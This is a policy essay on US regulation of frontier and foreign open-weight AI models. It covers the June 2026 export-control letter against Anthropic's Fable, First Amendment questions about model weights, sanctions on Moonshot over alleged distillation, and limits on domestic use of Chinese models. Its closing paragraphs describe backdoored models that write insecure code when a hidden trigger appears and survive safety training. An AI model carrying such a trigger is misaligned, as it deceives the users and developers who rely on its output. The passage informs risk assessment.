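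A useful certificate would therefore be narrow. It might record that in November 2026 a team with a stated budget removed the model's safeguards, retrained it on a listed set of documents and failed in all 200 attempts at one dangerous task. It would not cover a later version merged with another model, or what the model could do when directed by better software released in 2027. If retests of popular modified versions show that the certificate has become misleading, the regulator can warn defenders and ask hosts to remove those versions.

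Closed models face the same uncertainty. Anthropic writes that it worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute and private testers for thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards before launch. The government still restricted the model three days after launch, but Anthropic held the weights and could change what users received.

### Export licences and published information

The Commerce Department controls certain goods, software and technology through its Export Administration Regulations. Sending a controlled item abroad is an export. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States can also count as an export, known as a deemed export.

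The regulations do not cover published technology or software, meaning anything available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A file that anyone may download from a public website ordinarily qualifies. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* connects this exclusion to the First Amendment's protection of free access to information. There is also a practical case for the exclusion, because a licence requirement cannot keep foreigners from material they can get from a library.

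Oddly, the exclusion lets AI developers lawfully avoid export controls on model weights by publishing them. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the first export control on weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted published models, along with closed models less powerful than the best open one. A company would have needed a licence to send controlled weights to a single customer in many countries, but it could have published the same file worldwide without one if it was willing to give up control of the model and the revenue from it.

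The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the administration said the rule would have stifled American innovation.

A future Commerce rule could remove weights above a threshold from the exclusion for published material and require a licence before a developer first posts them. Commerce has already removed some encryption software, as well as files posted online that are ready to load into a machine that makes guns. Because foreigners can visit a public website, even a developer whose intended readers are all American would need a licence to publish. The rule would also raise the constitutional question directly.

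### The order of 12 June 2026

No rule controlling model weights was in force, so the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models by letter. The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch of Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting, re-exporting or transferring its Mythos and Fable models. The requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

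The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but the company turned both models off for everyone worldwide because its customer records did not let it verify each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). A drafter who wants a narrower result has to allow time for identity checks or name the customers to cut off.

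Commerce calls this kind of order an "is informed" letter. The department uses it to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for something previously unrestricted. Just Security notes that the department has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chip-making equipment bound for China, but calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Lawfare, this was also the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model instead of chips.

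The government's reasons remain disputed. Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence of a narrow way around Fable's safeguards, essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that other public models could do the same. David Sacks, giving the government's side, says Anthropic refused to fix the problem. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* points out that no one can decide between the two accounts from the public record, and that there was no published threshold or technical finding. CEPA adds that both the American and British governments had reviewed the model before its release. A developer could have learned little from this episode about what it must do to pass.

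The legal basis was also uncertain. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's authority plausible, but Harvard Law Review was more doubtful. The letter, which Bloomberg published on 16 June, cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered all foreign nationals. It also treated the use of a hosted model as a release of technology, even though Fable's customers receive answers, not the weights, and Commerce has traditionally regarded cloud computing as a service outside the regulations.

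Commerce could reply that foreigners can use enough of a model's answers to train a copy by distillation. Harvard Law Review compares this with software, where engineers can laboriously recover a program's source code from its machine-readable version, yet the regulations do not treat giving someone that version as a deemed export. The comparison seems sound, although distillation may be much more practical. The essay accepts in its footnotes that giving someone the weights themselves probably would be a release. Export law therefore applies more clearly to a private transfer of weights than to hosted access, which is all the letter stopped.

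The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June, but the controls ended before a court decided the case. On 26 June, Commerce allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to selected organisations. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement altogether, and Lutnick cited an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

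By then Anthropic had a new filter. In its account of the redeployment, Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, agreed that both were extremely strong. The order therefore produced a fix within 18 days, but the dispute over the evidence makes it hard to say whether the fix was worth the shutdown.

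If Anthropic had instead published Fable's weights on 9 June, people all over the world could have downloaded them before the letter arrived. As published software, the weights would probably have fallen outside the regulations. Even if Commerce had amended that exclusion the same afternoon, its letter was addressed to Anthropic, which could have deleted its own upload but not anyone else's copy. The new filter would not have helped either, because it runs on Anthropic's service and anyone with the weights could run the model without it. Khawam concludes that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. For the weights themselves, that means applying controls to the developer before publication.

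### Whether weights are speech

Any American rule that stops a developer from publishing weights will probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. A court would have to decide whether the amendment covers weights and, if it does, whether the government's reasons justify the restriction. Commentators who say that "code is speech" often assume that answering the first question also answers the second.

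The argument that the First Amendment covers model weights comes mainly from lawsuits over encryption. In the 1990s, US export rules required people to obtain a licence before publishing certain encryption programs online. Daniel Bernstein, an academic, sued to publish his own. In 1999 a federal appeals court in California ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers used source code, the human-readable form of a program, to state ideas precisely and check one another's work. The court expressed no opinion on object code, the form that a computer runs. It later withdrew the ruling for a rehearing that never took place. In a similar case in 2000, Junger v. Daley, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code generally, comparing it to a musical score that only trained people can read.

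Supporters of free-speech protection for weights can build on these cases. Researchers publish weights so that others can check their results and study how models work. Nobody can read a weight file by eye, but that might not matter if specialists can learn from it with the right tools, since few people can read a musical score either. Supporters can also cite Universal City Studios v. Corley, a 2001 decision about software for unlocking DVDs, in which the court presumed that even object code is covered when one programmer uses it to communicate with another.

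The reply is that people mostly use weights to make a computer do something. Weights resemble object code more than source code, since no person writes them and hardly anyone downloads them to read. A February 2026 ruling about files for 3D-printing guns strengthened this view. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026), writing for the Third Circuit (the federal appeals court for New Jersey and some neighbouring states), held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose, use or intent. She observed that robbing a bank might be an excellent way to teach someone to rob one, but that this does not make the robbery speech. She also rejected the comparison with music because a score, unlike a program, has no purely functional use.

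The court dismissed the case because Defense Distributed, the company that published the gun files, had not explained what each kind of file did or communicated, and had declined a chance to add the details. It did not find that the files were unprotected speech. In future cases, courts in the Third Circuit will look at the technical nature of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code conveys.

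Under that test, the same weight file could be treated differently depending on why it is published. A university team that publishes a small model with a paper, so that others can repeat its experiments, has a good claim to be communicating, while a company that provides a model for customers to run in their call centres has a weak one. A ban on publication would apply to both, so a drafter cannot rely on the argument that weights are merely functional. An exception for research transfers to people who agree to protect the file would reduce the burden on those with the strongest claims.

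Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court in August to review the decision, arguing that appeals courts now disagree about whether communicative code is covered automatically or only with further evidence of expression (Defense Distributed, 2026).

Even if free-speech law protects model weights, the government could still successfully defend a restriction on them. The courts in Junger and Corley both chose intermediate scrutiny. Under that standard, a restriction aimed at what code does, rather than the ideas it expresses, must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Corley court upheld the restriction on the DVD software, while the Junger court sent its case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met the standard. A rule on weights would stand a better chance if it depended on a model's tested ability to help make a virus than on its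 political answers. Evidence of added risk would also help, because a court is unlikely to see an important interest in blocking a file no more dangerous than those already available.

### A licence that could survive in court

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which stop speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they classify a restriction on open release as an administrative prior restraint. Both can be true if the restriction also limits protected expression, such as the text people produce with a model.

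In an earlier case involving Defense Distributed, another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, let federal export controls on gun files stand in 2016 while the lawsuit continued, largely because nobody could retrieve the files once they were online. That reasoning would favour the government early in a lawsuit over model weights. The majority did not decide whether the licensing rules were constitutional. According to *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a dissenting judge objected that officials should not be able to block lawful, unclassified information just by invoking national security, and criticised the almost unlimited discretion that the rules gave them to refuse a licence.

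It is unclear whether model weights are speech, but Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that Congress need not wait for an answer. He would build First Amendment protections into any licensing regime from the start, so that the law could survive whichever way the courts decide.

The Supreme Court's decisions on licensing speech indicate what those protections would have to include. Officials must follow definite standards, so that they cannot refuse a licence because they dislike the applicant. In Freedman v. Maryland, a 1965 film censorship case, the Court also required officials to decide within a short, fixed time. The government had to go to court and prove its case, and a judge had to rule promptly. The Court has since relaxed some of these requirements for permits unrelated to content, but a drafter would be unwise to assume that a licence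 to publish weights would qualify.

The June order would have failed this test badly. It came in a private letter, with no published standard or end date, and the export-control statute exempts decisions under it from most ordinary judicial review. The FRONTIER Act does better, since its orders expire and the Secretary has to justify them at a hearing. However, no court could review a provisional order on its merits until the Secretary had issued a final one. Before then, a developer could challenge the law itself as unconstitutional, but it is less clear that it could challenge the law's application to its own weights.

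A safer design would require a developer to submit its weights 30 days before publication, to be tested for a published list of dangerous capabilities. If the testers found one, the government would have to ask a judge within those 30 days to block the release, and the judge would have perhaps 14 more days to rule. If the government did not go to court, the developer could publish. That default is risky because nobody can reverse a release, and it would be reckless if CAISI lacked the staff to finish testing on time. Congress could allow one extension if the government showed a judge early test results specific to that model. Congress would also have to fund enough testers to keep extensions rare.

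## Sanctioning a foreign developer

Requirements to test a model or get a licence before publishing it work on developers that the government can take to court. Moonshot AI is in Beijing and needed no American permission to publish Kimi K3. The US government can still restrict what such a company buys from Americans and earns from them. In July 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened both kinds of restriction. He wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" for covert distillation that amounts to theft, Axios reported.

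The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign parties that may not receive controlled US goods and technology without a licence. The Treasury's blocking sanctions freeze a party's assets and forbid US persons to deal with it. A listing restricts what people send to the company, while blocking sanctions also cover what they receive from it. Press accounts often miss this difference and treat the two as a mild and a severe version of the same penalty.

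| | Entity List | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Export Administration Regulations | International Emergency Economic Powers Act and an executive order, or a more specific statute |
| Finding required | Reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against US security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so | The party meets the criteria in the order or statute, such as profiting from stolen trade secrets |
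| Who decides | A committee of four or five departments, by majority | Treasury, usually after consulting State and Justice |
| What US persons may no longer do | Supply the items named in the listing without a licence | Almost anything, including paying the party or being paid by it |
| Way off the list | A unanimous vote of the same committee | A petition to Treasury, or a lawsuit |

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

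The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, first published the list in 1997 to warn exporters about parties that might divert goods to weapons programmes. The grounds for listing are now much wider. BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* requires only "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a party has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. The regulation's examples include arming terrorists, obstructing an inspection and conduct that risks breaking the export rules. They do not include distillation, but they are not exhaustive, and a party can be listed without having broken any rule.

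The US government needs little proof to put a foreign company on the Entity List. In November 2026, Commerce added Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, and six other firms in Southeast Asia. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) notes that the rule cites a significant risk of diversion without finding that any took place. Suppliers now need a licence to send these firms anything subject to the export regulations, and officials will refuse applications by default.

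The End-User Review Committee, chaired by Commerce, makes the decision. State, Defense and Energy also have seats, and Treasury joins where appropriate. Any member can propose a name, and the committee must vote within 30 days unless all members agree to wait. According to CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, a majority can add a party to the list, but removing one requires a unanimous vote. If Commerce, State and Defense voted to list Moonshot and Energy voted against, Moonshot would be listed, and any one of the four could later block its removal. A department that loses a vote can appeal through two higher boards to the president.

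The procedure sets a deadline for voting but none for publishing the result, and a listing has no effect until Commerce publishes it. DeepSeek has benefited from this gap. In 2025 the committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies, according to a Reuters report relayed in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In June 2026 the administration was still holding the listings back to avoid friction with Beijing. A State Department official had earlier accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services, so diplomatic concerns evidently outweighed the security case for listing it.

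A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but it stays listed while the committee considers the request. The company must show that it has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume, or that it no longer poses the risk. The committee's decision is final within the department.

A listing does not automatically extend to a parent or a separately incorporated subsidiary. One of the seven firms listed in November is a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). That entry does not cover Alibaba itself, which publishes the Qwen models. In September 2025 Commerce extended listings to companies at least half owned by listed parties, then suspended the change until 9 November 2026. Anyone supplying an affiliate now has to check whether Commerce renewed the suspension. Without the ownership rule, a listed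 developer could set up a new company to do its buying, although a supplier who knew the company was a front would still break the law.

### Why a listing does not stop downloads

Putting Chinese laboratories on the Entity List would not prohibit Americans from downloading their published weights, although Axios wrote that it would "effectively cut off U.S. access without a license". When an American downloads K3, the file moves from Moonshot's side to the American's, and the Entity List governs transfers in the other direction. BIS's *Entity List FAQs* (2016), last updated in November 2025, states that the bureau has no jurisdiction over imports into the United States and that a listing does not prohibit purchases from the listed party. A listing does not by itself prohibit bank transfers either.

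BIS advises caution in any transaction with a listed party. It specifically warns buyers that the seller may have obtained American goods illegally. That is a reasonable concern when buying a second-hand server, but it matters little for model weights, because published software ordinarily falls outside the export regulations.

Commerce listed Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, in January 2025. Since then the company has trained GLM-5 on Huawei chips, and Hugging Face has lawfully used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in it suffered. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have incorporated Zhipu's models. The listing may have made Zhipu's work slower or more expensive, but it has not kept the company's models out of American software.

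Users have to be careful about what they send back to a listed developer. Suppose an American start-up adapts the developer's model and writes code that makes it run twice as fast. The start-up can publish the code for everyone, including the developer. But it may need a licence to send the code privately to the developer's engineers, or to show unpublished source code to one of them who is visiting California. A cloud company working closely with the developer to serve a new model would run into this problem often.

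### Blocking sanctions

Treasury's power comes mainly from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. The president must first declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat from abroad. An executive order then sets out which conduct can lead to sanctions. Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) adds the parties it sanctions to its list of Specially Designated Nationals, which is separate from the Entity List.

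Bessent would not need a new emergency declaration. A 2015 executive order on malicious cyber activity, which later presidents amended and renewed, covers foreign companies that knowingly profit from intellectual property or confidential business information taken by cyber means, if the theft threatens US security or the economy. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, also directs the president to penalise foreign parties responsible for significant theft of American trade secrets, and blocking their property is one of the available penalties.

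Whether distillation counts as such a theft is debatable. Distillation relies on a model's answers, and Anthropic sells those to anyone with an account, so it is awkward to call them secret. Treasury's better argument would rest on how the developer got the answers, for instance through thousands of accounts under false names that broke the terms of service. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has questioned the premise for a different reason. SiliconANGLE quotes him as finding it ironic that companies claim fair use of public data for training and then forbid others to distil their models.

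Once Treasury names a company, any of its property in the United States or in the hands of a US person is frozen. US persons may not pay it, sell to it, buy from it or provide services to it without permission. The same rules apply to any company that is at least half owned by blocked parties. Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, can make exceptions through general licences, which permit a whole class of dealings, such as winding up existing contracts within 60 days. A blocked company can petition OFAC for removal at any time by disputing the facts or showing that it has changed. It can also sue and put its factual case to a judge, although courts tend to defer to Treasury on national security.

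### Whether free weights are exempt

An exception in the emergency-powers statute could matter a great deal for open weights. The president may not use the statute to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of information or informational materials, whether commercial or not. Congress added this exception in 1988 and widened it in 1994. The current text, as CustomsMobile reproduces it, applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", and its examples include publications, films, photographs, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds. Great Lakes Customs Law's *Trump Tariff Exemption* describes the exception as a hard limit on presidential authority that officials have no discretion to waive.

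No court appears to have decided whether model weights are informational materials. The argument that they are starts with the statute's broad wording. A weight file is information in the everyday sense, Moonshot publishes it to the world, and Congress made clear in 1994 that its list of informational materials was not complete. The list includes CD-ROMs, which often carried software. In 2020 two federal courts relied on the same exception to block parts of President Trump's restrictions on the video app TikTok. The government said it was regulating business dealings, but the courts found that the restrictions would stop Americans from exchanging videos with people abroad, which the government may not do even indirectly under the statute.

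However, everything on the list is either a work that people read, watch or listen to, or a medium that carries such a work. TikTok's videos plainly qualified, but most people download weights to make a computer do something. The free-speech argument has the same weakness. The Justice Department has already taken the narrower view in a related rule on sending Americans' sensitive data to countries such as China. That rule repeats the exception almost word for word, in eCFR's *§ 202.502 Information or informational materials*, but a companion definition limits the term to expressive material and excludes technical or functional data. If a court accepted that reading for sanctions, the exception would not protect K3.

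The statute's exception does not protect exports of materials that the government controls for export on certain security grounds. This limit applies only to exports, so it would not help Treasury stop an American from obtaining weights from China, but it could matter to an American who sends an adapted version abroad. Even then, its reach is uncertain because the export law it refers to was repealed in 2018, as *OFAC IEEPA ECRA* explains.

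OFAC's own regulations draw a further line that seems more useful than the argument about expression. They generally protect only materials that are complete when the transaction takes place. Paying for a finished film is exempt, but commissioning a new one, or paying to have a film altered, is not. Applied to a model developer, and assuming that weights count as informational materials at all, the line would fall roughly as follows:

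- downloading the finished K3 weights, or paying a fee for them, would be exempt;
- paying Moonshot to adapt K3 to a customer's needs, or to develop its successor, would not be;
- using K3 on Moonshot's own servers probably would not be, since the company generates each answer on request.

This is a big gap, because in August Moonshot was negotiating a fee for finished weights with the large American cloud companies. A Treasury lawyer would presumably argue that revenue sharing pays for a continuing business relationship. A drafter who wants blocking sanctions to cover open weights should ask Congress to settle the point, since OFAC cannot narrow a statute by regulation. An amendment that singled out model weights would raise the First Amendment questions discussed in the previous section.

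### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop K3. He distinguished this from legitimate distillation, which the administration supports as a way to make smaller and cheaper models. He also said that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips and used them in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models", according to the Reuters report in The Standard. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy called the comments entirely unfounded.

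As reported, the accusation included no account records, technical comparisons or other evidence that outsiders could check. The most detailed public figures date from February, when Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, had together exchanged more than 16 million messages with its Claude models through about 24,000 fake accounts. If that is right, Moonshot was able to collect Claude's responses through fake accounts and had made a practice of it. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 only on 9 June, so the February figures cannot be evidence that anyone copied it.

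China's commerce ministry responded on 27 July, complaining that the Americans had ignored the "extremely short interval" (CSET's translation) between the release of Chinese models and of the leading American ones. The dates partly support this objection. Fable 5 had been available for only about two weeks, plus three days in June, when Moonshot opened K3 to customers, and nobody trains a model of K3's size from scratch in that time.

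But Moonshot could have used Fable's answers only in the last stages of training, which need far less text and computing. If it had wanted a million answers, to take an illustrative figure, 24,000 accounts could have collected them in fifteen days by asking fewer than three questions each per day. The short interval makes it very unlikely that Fable shaped most of K3, but it doesn't rule out Kratsios's narrower claim that Moonshot distilled Fable somewhere in K3's development. Anthropic's records of who asked what, and when, would be much better evidence than the length of the interval.

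In the same reply, the ministry denies that Chinese companies depend on distillation, but it also says that many American companies distil Chinese models and cites large multinationals that regard the technique as normal. CSET's editors point out the tension between these positions. The ministry also cites nearly 200 American start-ups that asked their government not to cut off Chinese models, and it promises "all measures necessary" against any action that substantially harms China's interests.

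BIS opened a formal investigation into whether Moonshot and other Chinese firms were using advanced American chips. The Information's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies' Access to Chips* quotes an administration official who said talks about listing Moonshot were preliminary. The chip accusation is a better basis for adding Moonshot to the Entity List than the distillation accusation, because getting restricted chips through a third country is close to the regulation's own example of conduct that risks breaking the export rules, and it leaves invoices, shipping papers and serial numbers as evidence. A listing would therefore stand up to scrutiny better if the government based it on the accusation that chips were obtained through Thailand.

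### Moonshot, a cloud host, a start-up and a user abroad

The two tools have very different effects on K3's developers and users. The table assumes a listing that covers all controlled items, as in the Megaspeed case.

| | If Commerce lists Moonshot | If Treasury blocks Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | Loses lawful supplies of US goods, software and technology; can still sell to Americans | Also loses American customers, assets within US reach and most dollar payments |
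| US cloud host | Can serve K3 and pay Moonshot; cannot send it controlled technology | Cannot make or carry out an agreement with Moonshot, unless the exemption applies |
| US start-up with a downloaded copy | Can carry on as before | Unclear |
| User abroad | Can carry on as before | Largely unaffected, unless a payment passes through a US bank |

Listing Moonshot would add less than it seems to, because US rules already restrict the sale of the most advanced chips to China. It would extend the licence requirement to ordinary servers and software, and to purchases that Moonshot makes in other countries. Commerce has traditionally treated renting computing in a foreign data centre as a service outside the export rules. Blocking sanctions would go much further, because foreign banks and investors that depend on dollars would probably stop dealing with the company too.

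Blocking sanctions on Moonshot would affect large cloud hosts because its licence requires them to sign a separate agreement with the company. Microsoft could not sign that agreement under the sanctions, so it would have no right to sell access to K3. A rule could also target large hosts directly, but that option belongs with limits on domestic use.

Moonshot could quickly undo much of this by republishing K3 under a permissive licence such as Apache 2.0. A host would then need no agreement with Moonshot and would owe it nothing. Moonshot would give up its American hosting income, but sanctions would already have cut that off. Treasury would then have to argue that merely running K3 is a dealing with Moonshot, a much harder case to make.

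A start-up with $3 million in revenue that downloaded K3 in July signs no contract with Moonshot and pays it nothing, so it is unclear whether sanctions on Moonshot would bar the start-up from using the model. Sanctions forbid dealing in property in which a blocked party has any interest, and Treasury could argue that Moonshot's copyright and licence terms give it an interest in every copy. The start-up could reply that it has no dealings with Moonshot, and could also rely on the exemption for informational materials.

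The nearest precedent is Tornado Cash, a set of programs that hide the origin of cryptocurrency payments. Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 and soon had to explain that Americans could still copy its open-source code, publish it and teach from it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that Tornado Cash's unchangeable programs were not property under the statute, since nobody could own or control them, and Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. K3's users would have a weaker case, because Moonshot claims rights in the model. The start-up's lawyer could not promise that using K3 was legally safe, and that doubt alone would lead many cautious companies to stop using it. If Treasury wants only to cut off Moonshot's income, it should issue a general licence for existing copies on the day it announces the sanctions.

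Neither an export listing nor Treasury sanctions against Moonshot would impose duties on a hospital in Brazil that runs K3 on its own machines. But a data centre in Thailand that passed American servers to Moonshot after a listing would break US export law, which still applies to the servers abroad. Treasury can also sanction foreigners who give a blocked company substantial help. That threat might persuade a large European host to drop K3, but it would not deter a criminal with a downloaded copy.

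### What sanctions could achieve

The case for sanctions does not depend on recalling K3. Just Security's article argues for weakening the developers themselves so that the next Chinese model is harder to build. It calls for tighter chip controls and urges Bessent to carry out his threat. Sanctions would raise Moonshot's costs, cut its income and make investors nervous, which would affect future models more than present ones.

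Sanctions might also deter other developers, if they expected copying to be punished. Suppose, with invented figures, that distillation saves a developer $200 million and sanctions would cost it $300 million. If the developer puts the chance of sanctions at 50%, its expected loss is $150 million and copying is still profitable. At 80%, the expected loss is $240 million and copying is no longer profitable. The DeepSeek episode made sanctions seem less likely, because every Chinese developer could see that a company the committee had already voted to list was still buying freely a year later.

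Threatening sanctions may be more useful than imposing them. The US government could have offered not to interfere in Moonshot's August negotiations with the cloud companies if the developer gave British and American testers time with each new model before publishing its weights. After sanctions, Moonshot would have little American income left to protect. The Entity List is poorly suited to such a bargain because one department can veto a removal that another has promised, unless the president steps in.

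Sanctions do not directly reduce the danger from a model, and this is the weakest part of the case for them. The July accusations concern how Moonshot built K3, not what K3 can do. Sanctions for theft would penalize a developer that distilled a harmless translation model but not one that honestly trained a model able to help make a virus. In November, while the threats still stood, Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which is far better at hacking than K3. To link the penalty to the danger, a government would have to penalize developers for publishing untested models, and neither tool has ever been used that way.

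A lack of public proof would not make a listing unlawful, but the government would lose support. Just Security's article warns that a ban without published evidence looks arbitrary to businesses and allied governments. Allied support matters because those countries' data centres and hosts can replace American ones. If sanctions were failing, the first sign would probably be traffic to K3 moving from American hosts to foreign ones while the total stayed the same. The effect of a listing can be judged by whether the developer's next model comes out on time and whose chips it was trained on.

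### Retaliation and the trade truce

China has similar tools. In April 2025 it put 16 American companies and organisations on its export control list and barred shipments to them of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. It has also restricted exports of gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that the electronics and defence industries need. Both measures are on hold under the trade truce that ended the 2025 tariff war. China could revive them in response to sanctions on Moonshot, which would hurt American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI. Any estimate of the cost of sanctions should include that harm as well as the loss to K3's users.

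The truce is probably the main reason neither threat has led to an order. Presidents Trump and Xi opened a dialogue on AI when they met at the White House on 24 September 2026. They also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) lists technology competition among the questions they left unresolved. Bessent, who had threatened the sanctions two months earlier, announced that the two sides would extend the truce by two months beyond its November expiry. According to *Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington* (2026), this postponed the dispute over technology restrictions until the next round of talks.

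New American restrictions tested the arrangement in November. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that on 9 November China's commerce ministry suspended its measures against the 16 American parties for another two months. In mid-November, days before Trump met Xi again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip rules, and a week after the meeting it listed Megaspeed. China did not retaliate at once. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports that China extended its pause on the metals restrictions and is waiting to see how Washington enforces the new rules. Xi wants stable relations with the United States before a party leadership congress in 2027.

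The November listings targeted companies suspected of moving chips, not the best-known model developers. In early December, Zhipu was still on the Entity List, but Moonshot and DeepSeek were neither on it nor under blocking sanctions. The two-month extensions expire around 10 January 2027.

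## Limiting the use and hosting of foreign models at home

Sanctions on a developer such as Moonshot either don't affect Americans who use its published weights or leave them unsure of their legal position. A government that objects to those uses can directly regulate the users and the companies that host models for them. These measures range from rules covering only the government's own computers to rules covering everyone in the country.

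| Measure | Legal basis in the United States | Example | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on government systems | Purchasing law and the annual defence acts | Orders to remove DeepSeek from Pentagon and civilian systems | In force |
| Duties on contractors and critical infrastructure | Contract terms; the powers of each industry's regulator | Bar on Chinese models in contract work and high-risk functions | In force for DeepSeek in some contracts; otherwise proposed |
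| Disclosure | A new statute or agency rule | Notices on company websites | Under discussion |
| Liability for hosts | Emergency powers for penalties; a statute for damages | Executive order on hosting Chinese models | Reported in September, apparently not signed |
| General ban | A new statute, or Commerce's power over foreign information technology | Senator Josh Hawley's import ban | Not passed |

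### What the House committees found

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published *Beijing's AI Playbook* on 20 November 2026. It is the main official attempt to find out how American companies use Chinese models. Over seven months, the committees questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US-based providers' computers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another model summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash told the committees that it had made "non-trivial" use of 25 Chinese model families, meaning that each had cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere built Composer 2, Cursor's flagship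 model, on a base model from Moonshot, which the public learned only after an independent developer discovered it.

Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. Use of open-weight models is hard to trace because a company that downloads the weights creates no invoice, customs entry or customer account. Investigators therefore depend on what the company tells them.

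The committees' main figure for the whole economy is that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the preceding year. This shows strong demand but is a poor measure of American use, because automated systems may download the same file repeatedly, a single download can serve all of Airbnb's guests, and people outside the United States also use these sites. The News' *China's open-source dominance threatens US AI lead* reports that a congressional advisory commission found Chinese models leading worldwide usage rankings, but those rankings don't measure how many American hospitals or power companies rely on the models.

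The committees made 12 recommendations. They would bar models made in China from the government's own systems and its contractors' federal work, with limited waivers. They would also bar these models from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. The committees call for a standard way of recording where a model came from, systematic testing of Chinese models, and an American open-weight initiative. They do not propose a general ban on private use.

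### Which dangers remain on the user's own machines

Critics of Chinese models often conflate three concerns: that data will go to China, that the models censor their answers, and that they contain hidden behaviour. Running a downloaded copy largely removes the concern about data, but not the other two.

**Data sent abroad.** CyberScoop reported that in 2025 the select committee called DeepSeek's website and app "a direct channel for foreign intelligence gathering on Americans' private data". Questions typed into a service run from China go to a company under Chinese jurisdiction. A weight file makes no network connections by itself, so Airbnb's use of Qwen on American servers does not send guests' messages to Alibaba. Some risk remains if the model works as an agent with internet access, or if the download includes code. A company can reduce that risk by loading only the weights, reading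 any accompanying code and blocking connections that the task doesn't need.

**Censorship.** Some services delete or replace a model's answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square massacre, and users who run the weights themselves avoid that filter. But developers also train models to avoid these subjects or repeat the official line, and the effects of that training remain in the downloaded weights. Users can reduce them by fine-tuning. In 2025 the American search company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to reduce censorship. Censorship is a serious problem in a history tutor but hardly matters in a program that sorts delivery complaints, so it is a weak reason to ban foreign models from both uses.

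A model could have hidden behaviour, such as working normally until a particular word or date appears and then writing insecure code. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained such behaviour into a model and showed that it could survive later safety training. No public evidence shows that Chinese developers have done this on any scale, as 凤凰网's *给特朗普送外卖的公司用中国AI，美议员忍不了* (2026), a Chinese news report on the DoorDash inquiry, also notes. This is only mildly reassuring, because testers are unlikely to find a trigger they don't know to look for.

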